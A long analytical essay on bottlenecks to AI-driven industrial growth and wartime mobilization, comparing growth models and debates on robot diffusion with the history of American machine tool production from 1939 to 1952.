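These are the times for electricity output to double with plants running day and night. At a saving rate of 50 percent, a half-year delay adds 1.7 years to the doubling time, more than three times the delay itself. The delays accumulate because new machines have to be running before they can help make the next ones. A new lathe may go into a plant that makes generators, and the generators into a power station, with a wait at each step.

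Binder estimates that electricity would take about four years to double, based on an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years, which he considers realistic. He assumes half a year for construction and about five weeks for equipment. As evidence that large plants can be built quickly, *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days. Most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders install the first materials at the start and the last just before opening. At today's ordinary speeds, the average delay would therefore be six months to a year, and electricity would take 4.3 to 5.8 years to double at a saving rate of 50 percent. Binder's estimate is thus already based on automated crews building faster than most human crews do now.

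### Other ways of producing

Faster methods than those of 2017 probably exist. Firms would no longer need offices for staff they had replaced. They could buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little extra value in an economy that doubles every year. Cheap robot labor would also make some old methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel.

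Binder estimates that removing the buildings and services that exist only for human workers would raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, assuming very short construction times. Better management, cheaper machines and more labor-heavy methods could together raise it to about 1.3, which would double output in six to seven months. In the simple transition formula, with v = 3 and 13 percent of GDP invested, raising the maximum rate from 0.68 to 1.28 shortens the first doubling from 4.1 years to 2.7.

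The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because most production in the first years has to come from existing equipment, and firms would have to design and build the cheaper machines before using them. The calculation also relies on estimates by the AI model Claude of how far firms could reduce the cost of each type of capital, and Binder notes that these are not based on empirical figures. He is more confident in the gain from removing offices and similar overhead.

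### What industry averages hide

The weakest part of Binder's transition model is its treatment of products within an industry. It counts a dollar's worth of one machine the same as a dollar's worth of any other, as if they were perfect substitutes, which hides shortages of particular machines. Between industries, the model sets the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, to zero. A factory that lacks electricity therefore cannot make do with more steel, and this assumption tends to exaggerate shortages.

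In 1952, Westinghouse's engine line needed 3,800 machine tools, 400 of them critical. Without those 400, it would have had 89 percent of its tools but produced no engines. A model that measures capacity by the dollar value of machinery would still have put the line at 89 percent of capacity, assuming the tools cost about the same.

The same can happen with a material or a part. Suppose a country makes $1 billion of metal castings a year, of which $10 million are a special type for power stations. If it needs three times as many of that type, total casting output has to rise by only 2 percent, and the model treats that capacity as available immediately. But if only two foundries can pour that type, and both are already at full capacity, the power stations have to wait until someone equips a third.

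Using more detailed tables slightly raises the maximum growth rate, from 0.53 with 71 industries to 0.56 with 398 (at present hours), because the economy can leave out more of the products it doesn't need. This is some evidence that averaging within industries does not badly distort long-run growth, but it is much weaker evidence about the first few years, because the maximum rate describes an economy that has already built enough of everything. The capital data are also less detailed than the 398 industries. Statisticians record capital for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gave each narrow industry the capital needs of the broad one it belongs to. He also had to piece together the robot industry from others, such as machinery, electronics and cars, so a shortage of a particular gear could not appear in it.

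One reader of the series thought that advanced computer chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, because their supply chain is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that he was skeptical of such a bottleneck. But he had not looked into it in detail, and said he might be missing it because his tables group chips into a larger industry. The small share is weak evidence against a bottleneck, since the 400 critical tools at Westinghouse were also a small share of the total.

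Another reader objected that the four hours of battery storage Binder had assumed for a solar-powered economy would not provide reliable electricity, and Binder agreed. The objection matters because solar power might otherwise let a country avoid waiting for the parts of conventional power stations that are slow to make. Even with four hours of storage, the maximum growth rate in a solar-powered economy is 0.45 a year at 2030 costs, compared with 0.79 for the present mix of fuels.

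Averaging the delays causes a similar problem. Suppose 95 percent of a power station, by value, takes six months to make and install, and the other 5 percent takes 30 months. The average delay is just over seven months, but the station cannot open for 30 months because it needs the slow part. Binder later gave each industry its own delay and found that the long-run growth rate barely changed, at 0.68 a year compared with 0.63 in his simpler version. However, he based the delays on how long each product takes to make and left out the time orders spend in the queue. A large power transformer, for instance, takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one.

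His approach is reasonable for an economy already growing steadily, because planners would order the slow 5 percent of each power station two years before the rest, and manufacturers would have expanded enough to keep the queue short. But the first power stations of a buildout would face today's queues, and their slow parts would arrive on time only if someone had ordered them about two years earlier.

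## The case that the slowest inputs keep setting the pace

A power station that lacks 5 percent of its parts cannot open, however cheap and plentiful the other 95 percent become. Some economists think economies behave in much the same way. If they are right, total output might grow slowly even if AI could transform most of industry, because output would depend on the work that AI improved least.

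*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), turns this idea into a model of economic growth. They call the work very preliminary.

### The weak-links model

In the model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential. Growing wheat, for example, includes tilling the soil and planting the seed. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. With a sum in place of the integral that Jones and Tonetti use, output is:

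Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + ...)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that people or machines do, a₁ and a₂ are weights for how much each task matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, which simplifies the formula to:

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + ...

Suppose there are only two tasks, wiring and everything else, with equal weights and 100 units of each, so that output is 100. Ten times as much of everything else raises output to 182, and a thousand times as much raises it to 199.8, but no amount can raise it above 200. Jones and Tonetti call tasks like wiring "weak links". Output has a ceiling of this kind whenever σ is below one.

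Jones and Tonetti find evidence in American history for weak links, tasks whose slow improvement holds back total output. Between 1950 and 2023, the productivity of American business grew by 1.2 percent a year. Over the same period, machines got better at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Yet Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had not moved more tasks from people to machines after 1950, essentially all the productivity growth would have disappeared, even with the machines improving as fast as they did.

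This calculation depends on the share of tasks machines did in each year, and the evidence for that share is thin. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and say when machines took them over. The answers put the share at about a third in 1950 and four-fifths in 2023. If machines actually took over tasks at half that rate, keeping the 1950 division of tasks between people and machines would have eliminated at least 45 percent of the growth, which is still a lot but no longer all of it.

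The evidence for a low σ is better. Most studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital find an elasticity below one, typically about 0.5. Spending on computers also suggests a low σ. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of business income spent on computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

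### A slow explosion

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti let research benefit from automation too. Better ideas improve the machines, which take over more tasks and raise output. Some of the extra output pays for more research. The simulation starts in 2020 with output per person growing at 1.4 percent a year. People improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, and machines improve about 5 percentage points faster. The economy invests 20 percent of its output.

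| Year | Growth of output per person | Output per person compared with steady 1.4 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1.8 percent | 1.04 times |
| 2060 | 2.4 percent | 1.19 times |
| 2080 | 3.1 percent | 1.55 times |
| 2100 | 4.3 percent | 2.45 times |

In this baseline, the share of tasks that people do approaches zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti also simulate two other futures. In one, machines eventually do everything, so growth explodes. In the other, people always keep 3 percent of the tasks, so growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year. All three paths look almost the same for 75 years. The results are more sensitive to research productivity. If AI gave it a permanent, one-time boost of 25 percent, output per person in 2040 would be 22 percent above the old trend instead of 4 percent.

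The simulation mostly extends the past pace of automation, so it does not show what would happen if AGI arrived in a particular year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that it contains no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. New ideas in the model also improve every task by a fixed rule, although firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. He admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the theory and conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if research were not automated.

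The 4 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to a mobilization with AGI. The idea of weak links is more useful because it applies to any input that a state cannot expand quickly.

### When 5 percent stays fixed

Suppose some tasks account for a share r of today's costs and their output cannot grow, while everything else becomes unlimited. Total output can then rise at most to:

maximum gain = r^(−σ/(1−σ))

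If r is 0.05, output can rise 20-fold when σ is 0.5 (an exponent of −1) but can only about double when σ is 0.2 (an exponent of −0.25).

| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software (2 percent of costs) | Unlimited cognitive work (one third of costs) | Everything unlimited except 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
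| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

The shares for software and cognitive work come from Jones and Tonetti. They find that unlimited AGI without robots would raise output by only half at their preferred σ. But this assumes that physical work continues exactly as before, with no office workers moving into it and no AI directing it.

If output rises 20-fold with the same amount of wiring, each unit of output contains a twentieth as much wiring as before. That might be possible over decades, if factories made wall panels with the cables already inside and architects designed buildings that need fewer circuits. But a contractor who has to finish a munitions plant by Christmas must work with today's drawings, parts and building code, and can perhaps save a little cable. At a σ of 0.2, users could cut the scarce input per unit of output to about half, and at zero they couldn't cut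 it at all.

So σ should be lower over months than over decades, and months matter most to a mobilizing state. Jones and Tonetti's data cover periods of a decade or more, and they note that labor and capital replace each other more easily once firms can shift tasks from people to machines, which takes time. The forging presses of the 1950s, for example, could replace some machine tools but were not due in time to help Westinghouse.

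Nobody seems to have measured σ for a whole economy over a few months, and the 0.2 used here is only illustrative. AI might also raise σ. Engineers who could redesign a product in a day would find substitutes much sooner than the engineers of 1952 did, and a government could choose weapons that need less of the scarce inputs. But someone would still have to test the new design and make the tooling for it.

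### Whether freed workers can fill the gap

In reply to the argument from weak links, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He expects that by then AI would probably be able to do that task too.

Both arguments give 20. The calculation with σ at 0.5 reaches it because industry comes to use much less of the scarce work per unit, even though nobody changes jobs. In Binder's argument, everybody changes jobs, so industry can use as much of the scarce work per unit as before. His argument therefore holds even if σ is zero, but it requires the freed workers to have the missing skill or gain it quickly.

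Imagine a construction program that employs 1,000 people, 50 of them electricians. AI and robots take over the other 950 jobs, so wiring now limits how much the program can build. If the 950 displaced workers all moved to wiring and were as good at it as the electricians, the program could build 20 times as much. If they were half as good, it could build 10.5 times as much, and if they were only a tenth as good, 2.9 times.

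Even poor substitutes would thus help a great deal, which favors Binder. But the arithmetic holds only if bad work is worth something. A novice who pulls cable slowly still gets some of it done, but one who miswires a switchboard may take up more of an electrician's time than he saves, since the electrician has to find and correct the fault. Precision grinding is similar, because a gear outside its tolerance is scrap.

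Training also takes time. Suppose each novice has to spend a year beside a qualified electrician, who can take only one at a time. The number of electricians then doubles each year, and reaching 1,000 takes a little over four years. With a four-year apprenticeship, it takes about 17. AI instruction might remove the need for a human teacher and shorten the training. If it did both, Binder's reply would be strong for most trades.

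Freed office workers would still relieve only shortages of people, not of grinding machines or transformers. If a particular machine is the scarce 5 percent, output can grow only as fast as industry can build more of those machines or learn to use fewer of them.

### How long robots would take to spread

Robots could supply the missing labor without retraining anyone, but Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, the editor Clara Collier asked them when AI systems and their machines could keep going and multiply without human help. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and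 puts his median estimate at 50.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He bases this partly on Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunch. When he visited in about 2020, the robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis already work, but he thinks the company will need years more to replace most human taxi drivers.

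Repair is a large part of Lee's argument. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Lee also expects simpler machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with a person on site to do the rest, whether at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space with a fiber-optic cable. He thinks this work would still require tens of millions of people. Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

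Cotra answers that robots are of little use today mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, so better AI would have bodies to control. She expects AI companies to train their systems on the tacit knowledge in chip plants because it would be profitable, or else to build AI that learns an unfamiliar job by reading and trial and error. Binder also doubts that hardware is the obstacle. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. These examples are good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work, but not that the machines would be cheap or durable, which is Lee's concern.

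Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate once production was clearly doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it has started, but said that repair costs do not. Their numbers are closer than they seem. If makers built 10,000 robots this year and doubled production annually, they would have built 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17, ignoring those that wear out. Both figures fall within Lee's 10 to 20 years. They disagree mostly about whether annual doubling has begun. That disagreement matters less to a mobilizing state than to Cotra's question, because the first million robots, which would take under seven years at this pace, could already staff many arms plants.

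Lee also conceded that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hoped people would not put up with it. His doubts about robots therefore do little to weaken the case for AI-directed labor.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change even if AI improves quickly. In a 2025 guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI affects the economy only when people use it, and that better AI does not remove the obstacles to using it. Developers have to turn a model into products, users have to learn to use them, and then organizations and sometimes laws have to change. Each step has its own speed limit. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, where firms had to reorganize, and to self-driving cars, which took decades.

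Access to AI spreads much faster than use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. In a presentation to the World Bank, Narayanan cited figures that put generative AI use at about 40 percent of American adults but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Their finding that AI seldom speeds up the parts of a job that hold it up bears directly on mobilization. The parts it does speed up are usually ones that earlier technology has already made fast, and the bottlenecks often persist because of regulation or other outside constraints. If a facility's permit takes a year, for instance, producing the drawings in an hour instead of a month may not make it open any sooner.

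The figures on use come from peacetime and from AI well short of AGI, so they are weak evidence about a government that can order factories to change. Binder thinks AGI would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, since employers could simply give it jobs. He also calls a few years of delay a rounding error next to the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. That is fair for long-run growth but not for a war, which can be over in a few years. The United States fought in the Second World War for less than four years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

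War removes some of these obstacles, but mobilization still takes time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander recalls that Ford's Willow Run plant was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for a factory. The project had almost unlimited money and political support, and could draw on Ford's existing plants and staff. AI 2027 assumes superintelligence could do in one year what officials of the 1940s did in three, but Alexander, who co-wrote it, says he is skeptical.

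### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four inputs.

| Input | AI removes the shortage within months | Shortages cost a few years | The slowest inputs keep setting the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Novices with AI instruction do expert work almost at once | Robots do most jobs, and freed workers cover the rest | Some trades still need years of practice |
| Machine tools | Converted factories already have nearly all they need | Machinery output starts small but doubles within months | Particular types stay scarce, and making them takes other scarce tools |
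| Long-lead equipment | Planners design around it or buy it from other users | Electricity output takes about four years to double | Queues for a few products delay every project that needs them |
| Robot parts | Robots soon build the factories that make their parts | Robots are a small share of capital, so parts are a minor limit | Gears, hands and repairs keep useful robots scarce |

People would disagree less about skill if they knew how much of a trade a person can do after a few weeks of good instruction, and less about machine tools if they knew how fast their makers can expand when money and orders are no obstacle.

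The dispute over long-lead equipment depends on how much of the lead time is spent waiting in a queue, which manufacturers could shorten by expanding. Robot parts raise the same problem at an earlier stage. A gear supply that limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year is a minor obstacle if gear makers can double their output in six months, but a serious one if they must first wait two years for grinding machines.

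## How fast machine tool output grew from 1939 to 1943

A gear maker's wait for grinding machines depends on how fast the builders of those machines can expand. The value of machine tools delivered by American builders roughly doubled each year from 1939 to 1942. The number of machine tools in American factories grew much more slowly, and the growth of the scarcest types fell between the two.

### The industry in 1939

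In the autumn of 1939, Time's *Bottlenecks* described most machine-tool builders as small family firms with little capital for expansion. They worked much like artisans, and a specialized machine could take up to two years. Business had been poor for a decade. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) puts American deliveries between 1929 and 1938 at only $100 million a year.

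The country's stock of machine tools had shrunk and aged. Metalworking plants had about 1.05 million in 1930 but only 940,000 at the start of 1940, and they had bought fewer than a third of those since 1929. The number of production grinders, which finish engine parts and other close-fitting pieces, fell from about 94,000 to 57,000. Warner & Swasey surveyed 121,000 tools at 251 companies and found that two-thirds dated from before 1928 and fewer than a tenth from 1936 to 1938, when designs had improved most.

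Early in 1940, Time reported that the aircraft industry had a backlog of $750 million and expected another $1 billion in Allied orders. Machine tool builders had delivered about $200 million worth of machines in all of 1939. Monarch, Sundstrand and several other builders told customers they might have to wait a year or more. Car makers, usually the builders' biggest customers, were also ordering equipment for their 1941 models.

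Machine tools became the first bottleneck because they come so early in the chain of production. *Production Goes to War*, a booklet from the War Production Board, which directed American war industry from January 1942, gives the example of a tank. The press that forms the turret takes longer to build than the tank, and the boring mill that cuts the turret's ring to within two-thousandths of an inch takes longer still.

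### Deliveries doubled every year

According to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, an article from early 1942, deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941. That is a factor of 4.2 in 24 months, so:

doubling time = 24 × ln 2 / ln 4.2 = 11.6 months

The machine tool builders' association gave a lower figure for 1941, which would make the doubling time 12.3 months. The best figure for 1942 comes from Swan Bergstrom's testimony ten years later.

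| Year | Deliveries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $200 million | Time |
| 1940 | $450 million | Builders' association, in Time |
| 1941 | $775 million or $840 million | Builders' association; Time |
| 1942 | $1.54 billion | Bergstrom, in the report of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business |

Over the three years, deliveries grew 7.7-fold, again doubling about every 12 months. The sources probably don't all count the same machines. Bergstrom's figures for the 1950s include presses and other machines that form metal without cutting it, and his 1942 figure may too. Ristuccia and Tooze give an average of $100 million a month from April 1942 to June 1943, about a fifth below Bergstrom's monthly average for 1942. But even if 1942 deliveries were only $1.2 billion, the doubling time would be 14 months. The War Production Board had asked for about $2 billion of machine tools in 1942,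 so by Bergstrom's figure the industry delivered about three-quarters of that.

Employment grew from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941, doubling every 18 months or so. Dollar output per worker therefore rose by 64 percent, from about $4,650 a year to $7,640. Much of this rise may have had nothing to do with efficiency. Suppose that prices went up by 10 percent, that the working week lengthened from 40 hours to 50, and that subcontractors came to make 15 percent of the output. The output per hour of the builders' own workers would then have risen by only about 1 percent:

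1.64 × 0.85 / (1.10 × 1.25) = 1.01

These three numbers are invented, but they are not unrealistically high. According to Bergstrom, the subcontractors' share was a little over a fifth in 1952, higher than at the peak in 1942. So the builders may have quadrupled their output almost entirely by adding people, hours and other firms' workshops. Keeping output per hour steady with so many new workers was an achievement. It also suggests that AI could have raised output further if it had made each worker more productive, which the wartime industry never managed to do.

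AI 2027 assumes a buildup five times this fast. At that speed, deliveries would double every ten weeks. If each machine still took six months to make, builders would have to start about six machines for every one they finished.

### The national stock grew more slowly

The industry could double its output so fast partly because it was very small. The number of tools in American metalworking plants rose from 896,000 at the start of 1940 (on a slightly narrower count than the one above) to 1,518,000 at the end of 1944. The stock grew 69 percent in five years, a rate that would double it in 6.6 years.

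Even at its peak rate of delivery in 1942, the industry would have needed more than three years to double the 1940 stock of machine tools, assuming no machines went abroad or replaced worn-out ones. Based on prices that Ristuccia and Tooze collected, the average tool added during the war cost about $5,500, so the deliveries of 1942 amounted to roughly 280,000 machines.

Yet American metalworking output grew 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944. Ristuccia and Tooze divide the growth since 1929 into the part due to more tools, the part due to more workers, and a remainder they attribute to greater efficiency:

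output growth = 0.3 × growth in tools + 0.7 × growth in workers + efficiency

2.82 = 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 1.33 + 1.78

The weights 0.3 and 0.7 are conventional. Additional tools account for about 4 percent of the growth, additional workers for a third, and efficiency for nearly two-thirds. "Efficiency" includes running each machine for more hours a day and making one product in long runs instead of many in short ones. Ristuccia and Tooze warn that such calculations are especially rough for war economies.

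Some types of machine tool had to increase in number nearly as fast as output, or faster, so the average understates how much machine tools mattered.

| Type of tool | Number in 1945 compared with 1940 |
|---|---|
| Thread grinders | 7.8 times |
| Honing and lapping machines | 6.7 times |
| Gear cutters of the shaper type | 6.7 times |
| Precision boring machines | 6.3 times |
| Centerless grinders | 4.8 times |
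| Internal grinders | 4.4 times |
| All machine tools | 1.7 times |

Ristuccia and Tooze call tools such as thread grinders and internal grinders "bottleneck tools" and suggest treating them as preconditions for the growth in output. The country had 767 thread grinders in January 1940 and 5,941 five years later, so the number doubled about every 20 months. The number of internal grinders doubled about every 28 months. If nearly all of the growth came before 1944, as the early peak in deliveries suggests, the doubling times were closer to 16 and 22 months.

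These figures are probably the most useful ones for the dispute about AI. The stock of the scarcest machines doubled in roughly a year and a half to two years, under a government that eventually gave them high priority. That is slower than in Binder's model, where machinery output as a whole doubles within months, but much faster than one would expect if the slowest inputs could hardly grow.

### How the builders expanded

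Machine tool builders more than doubled their sales in 1940 but added only 30 percent to their floor space, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Most of the increase therefore came from working existing shops harder. Most builders resisted pressure to expand and would rather have rationed their customers. By December the industry had a backlog equal to about a year of output at full capacity.

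Extra shifts can explain only part of the growth, because going from one shift to three can at most triple output, and deliveries rose almost eightfold. A trade history, American Machinist's *1940s* (2000), says that Monarch was the first company in the country to run two shifts for the war. Cincinnati Milling once built 1,000 machines in four weeks. In April 1941, President Roosevelt asked for tool production 24 hours a day, seven days a week. But Rosenblatt quotes Donald Nelson, who later ran the War Production Board, as writing that the necessary craftsmen were scarce and lived in only a few parts of the country.

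Other firms' workshops supplied some of the rest. William Knudsen, the president of General Motors whom Roosevelt had brought in to help run defense production, scolded machine tool builders in 1940 for subcontracting too little. Spare capacity existed. R. Hoe, the largest American maker of printing presses, had a big foundry and machine shop idle because publishers were buying few presses. By late 1939 it was making recoil mechanisms for guns there, on machines the government had installed.

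Priority ratings and export controls changed who got the tools. British buyers took about a fifth of the industry's output in 1940, and that December the US government put many more types under export control. The export controls kept tools at home but did not increase total output. Reallocating tools could still raise weapons output because half-equipped factories produce nothing, as the Korean War programs later demonstrated.

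Some machines also needed less skill to run. On a turret lathe, a skilled worker sets the cutting tools in advance, and an unskilled operator then brings each one into position by moving levers in a fixed order. American plants had 48,000 turret lathes in 1940 and 102,000 in 1945. Toolmakers also improvised when materials were scarce. They measure from very flat plates, and steel ones were hard to get during the war, so one machinist asked a monument company for a "very flat tombstone". Granite plates became a regular product. AI engineers might find many such substitutes, and find them sooner.

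### When the shortage ended

Output peaked in 1942. Monthly deliveries still averaged about $100 million until June 1943, so the general shortage probably ended between late 1942 and the middle of 1943, about three years after builders began quoting one-year waits. Some types of machine tools may have stayed scarce longer. Nelson recalled that the bottleneck had improved somewhat but "always remained narrow".

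By then other shortages were holding up production. On July 4, 1942, the government had to cut back its shipbuilding program because it was short of steel plate, glass, and components such as valves, turbines and engines. Its main answer to the scarcity of metals was the Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942. Each military service or other large claimant told the War Production Board how much steel, copper and aluminum it needed. The Board divided up the expected supply, and each claimant then had to fit its programs to its share.

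Most historians credit the plan with breaking the bottlenecks, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) argue in *The Paradox of Planning* that it came too late. Munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, but the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when the government was already starting to cut some production. They think the earlier delay may simply have been the time needed to build factories and equipment, and that markets did much of the coordinating.

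If they are right, a better planner would have gained less than the standard story suggests. The dates are strong evidence that this plan did not cause the surge, but weaker evidence against planning in general, because the most damaging choices came earlier. A tool that reached an engine plant in 1942 had often been ordered in 1940 or 1941, when officials had neither a sound estimate of needs nor a working system of priorities. The plan also seems to have started slowly partly because skilled staff were scarce. In the papers of Ferdinand Eberstadt, its designer, the files on the plan deal almost entirely with staffing, apparently because few people who understood materials control were willing to work full-time in Washington. AI could presumably have filled those jobs at once.

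### The Reuther plan

Taking tools from factories that already have them is faster than building new ones, and AI 2027 relies on this. Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, made a similar proposal in December 1940. He told radio listeners that the car industry used only half of its maximum capacity over the year and could adapt the other half to making aircraft (Reuther 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). He said that many of the industry's tool and die makers, the machinists who make the special tooling for production lines, were also partly idle.

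The plan was to produce 500 fighters a day after six months of preparation, or about 150,000 a year, according to *Serious Study*, a press report from the same week. It relied on spare capacity equivalent to about 4 million cars a year, more than the combined car production of Britain, Germany, France, Italy, the Soviet Union and Japan.

The government did not adopt Reuther's plan in that form. In March 1942 he and Wilson, the president of General Motors, debated publicly whether the industry had converted as fast as it could, according to a report in the archive folder *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942). An article in the same folder is sympathetic to Reuther's idea but calls the figure of 500 a day ridiculous, because Detroit lacked certain key machine tools and skills in late 1940.

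Reuther expected to reach 150,000 planes a year with the machine tools of 1940. In 1944, at the height of the war effort, the whole American aircraft industry made just over 96,000 with about 2.1 million workers. The comparison is a little unfair to Reuther because many of those planes were bombers, which take far more work than a fighter. But the industry also had more tools by then. The country's stock of centerless grinders, for example, grew from 3,105 in 1940 to 14,769 by 1945.

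So even if most car-making tools could also make aircraft parts, an aircraft engine line in Detroit would have had to wait for whatever critical tools it lacked, as the Westinghouse line did in 1952. Those were likely to be the precision machines that everyone else wanted too. Plants could switch more easily to simple products. *Converting Industry* (1942), an official broadcast, mentions a plant that went from making orange squeezers to making gages and another that went from hair curlers to aircraft clamps.

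Reuther's argument about the delay was stronger. Car makers built their last passenger cars on February 10, 1942, more than 13 months after his speech. Until then, they used metal, skilled workers and machine time to make cars. No shortage of equipment forced the government to wait that long, so an earlier decision would have brought some war production forward.

Reuther's plan would also have been more modest and more useful with better information about which idle machines could make which parts. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, describes how prewar planners assigned factories to particular products and meant to survey what each could make. Congress was slow to pay for the surveys, and many were out of date by the time the planners finished them, so nobody could quickly check how much of the spare capacity in Reuther's plan was the right kind. AI with access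 to factory records could probably keep such a survey up to date and match idle machines to parts.

### Germany had more tools

Germany had about 990,000 machine tools in 1938, about 50,000 more than the United States had at the start of 1940, and a larger share of Germany's were new. Germany still had slightly more in January 1945, with 1.57 million. But German metalworking output only doubled between 1939 and 1944, while American output grew 4.6-fold. Ristuccia and Tooze calculate that output per machine tool rose by 131 percent in the United States and by 28 percent in Germany.

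One reason is that Germany had already been rearming for years by 1939 and its metalworking output was 60 percent above its 1929 level, while American output was 17 percent below its own. From 1929 to 1944, growth was much more similar, at 3.8-fold for the United States and 3.3-fold for Germany. Much of the rapid American growth after 1939 thus came from putting idle people and machines back to work. Gropman notes that five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941.

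Germany also bought different tools. It ended the war with 284,000 engine lathes, the standard general-purpose type, twice the American number. It had only 9,500 multiple-spindle automatics, which machine several parts at once with little attention, against 45,000 in the United States. Germany had doubled its holdings of these machines too, and Ristuccia and Tooze suspect it could not get more. Bombing and the use of half-starved forced laborers also held down German productivity, so the mix of tools can explain only part of the gap.

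A country that mobilizes when most of its people and plants are already busy would probably fare more like Germany. Office workers freed by AI could fill the role of the unemployed in 1940, but the country would still lack the idle machines that were available then.

### The shortage returned in 1950

The wartime industry made about 800,000 machine tools, and some 300,000 of them became surplus after 1945. Despite that supply, builders had almost two years of orders on their books a year after the Korean War began.

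Many of the old tools were of the wrong kind. Boyer, the aircraft production official, told the senators that the tools of 1940 could not make the weapons of 1950, mainly because jet engines had replaced piston engines. A mission to Japan inspected about 26,000 machine tools that the occupation authorities were holding as war reparations. It was looking for American-made machines of the critical types and judged only about 150 acceptable. The heavy planers and boring mills that defense plants needed most were very rare.

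Standard machines were also scarce. The president of Cincinnati Milling complained to Time in 1951 that two-thirds of the company's energy went into standard models when it should have been designing special tools for new weapons. A New England builder had a machine on its shop floor that was finished except for a small electric starter.

The industry grew almost as fast as it had in the mobilization a decade earlier. Deliveries rose from about $25 million in July 1950 to $86 million in January 1952, doubling every ten months. Time's *Troubleshooter* mentions a 12 percent price increase, and adjusting for it gives a doubling time of 11 months. The two growth rates are not independent evidence, since both come from the same industry recovering from a slump.

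Bergstrom expected output to reach a yearly rate of $1.38 billion by July 1952. Bergstrom's view that this compared well with 1942, even after allowing for higher prices, is doubtful. A Florida manufacturer testified that an automatic screw machine he had bought for around $10,000 in 1945 cost $20,500 by the time of his testimony. If other prices had risen as much, the industry would have been making less than half as many machines as in 1942.

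The shortage reduced what the military could plan for. The Air Force first wanted 2,400 aircraft engines a month, then cut the target in stages to 800 and moved the peak from 1953 to 1955. According to Boyer, the early cuts reflected what industry could realistically produce, and the last one was purely budgetary.

A country can lose much of its machine tool capacity in a few years, as Japan did. In 1943 about 445 Japanese firms built 60,134 machine tools. By early 1952 only 33 firms were still building them, at about 5,000 a year. The mission found plenty of skilled workers but few original designs, no precision bearing industry, and a lack of certain alloy steels. AI could have helped with the designs, but the bearings and steel would have had to come from new plants or from abroad.

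### The industry today

The United States no longer leads the machine tool industry. *Machine Tools* (Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg, 2021) names China, Germany and Japan as the most important producers, and lists the United States among the other major ones, with Italy, South Korea and Taiwan. Nearly all of China's very large output goes to Chinese factories, while the other major producers export a substantial share of theirs.

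China could therefore divert new tools from its civilian buyers to arms plants. The United States could do the same with the tools it makes, and in 1940 it also had exports it could hold back. For tools it doesn't make, it would have to rely on builders in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, whose governments might want the same tools in a crisis.

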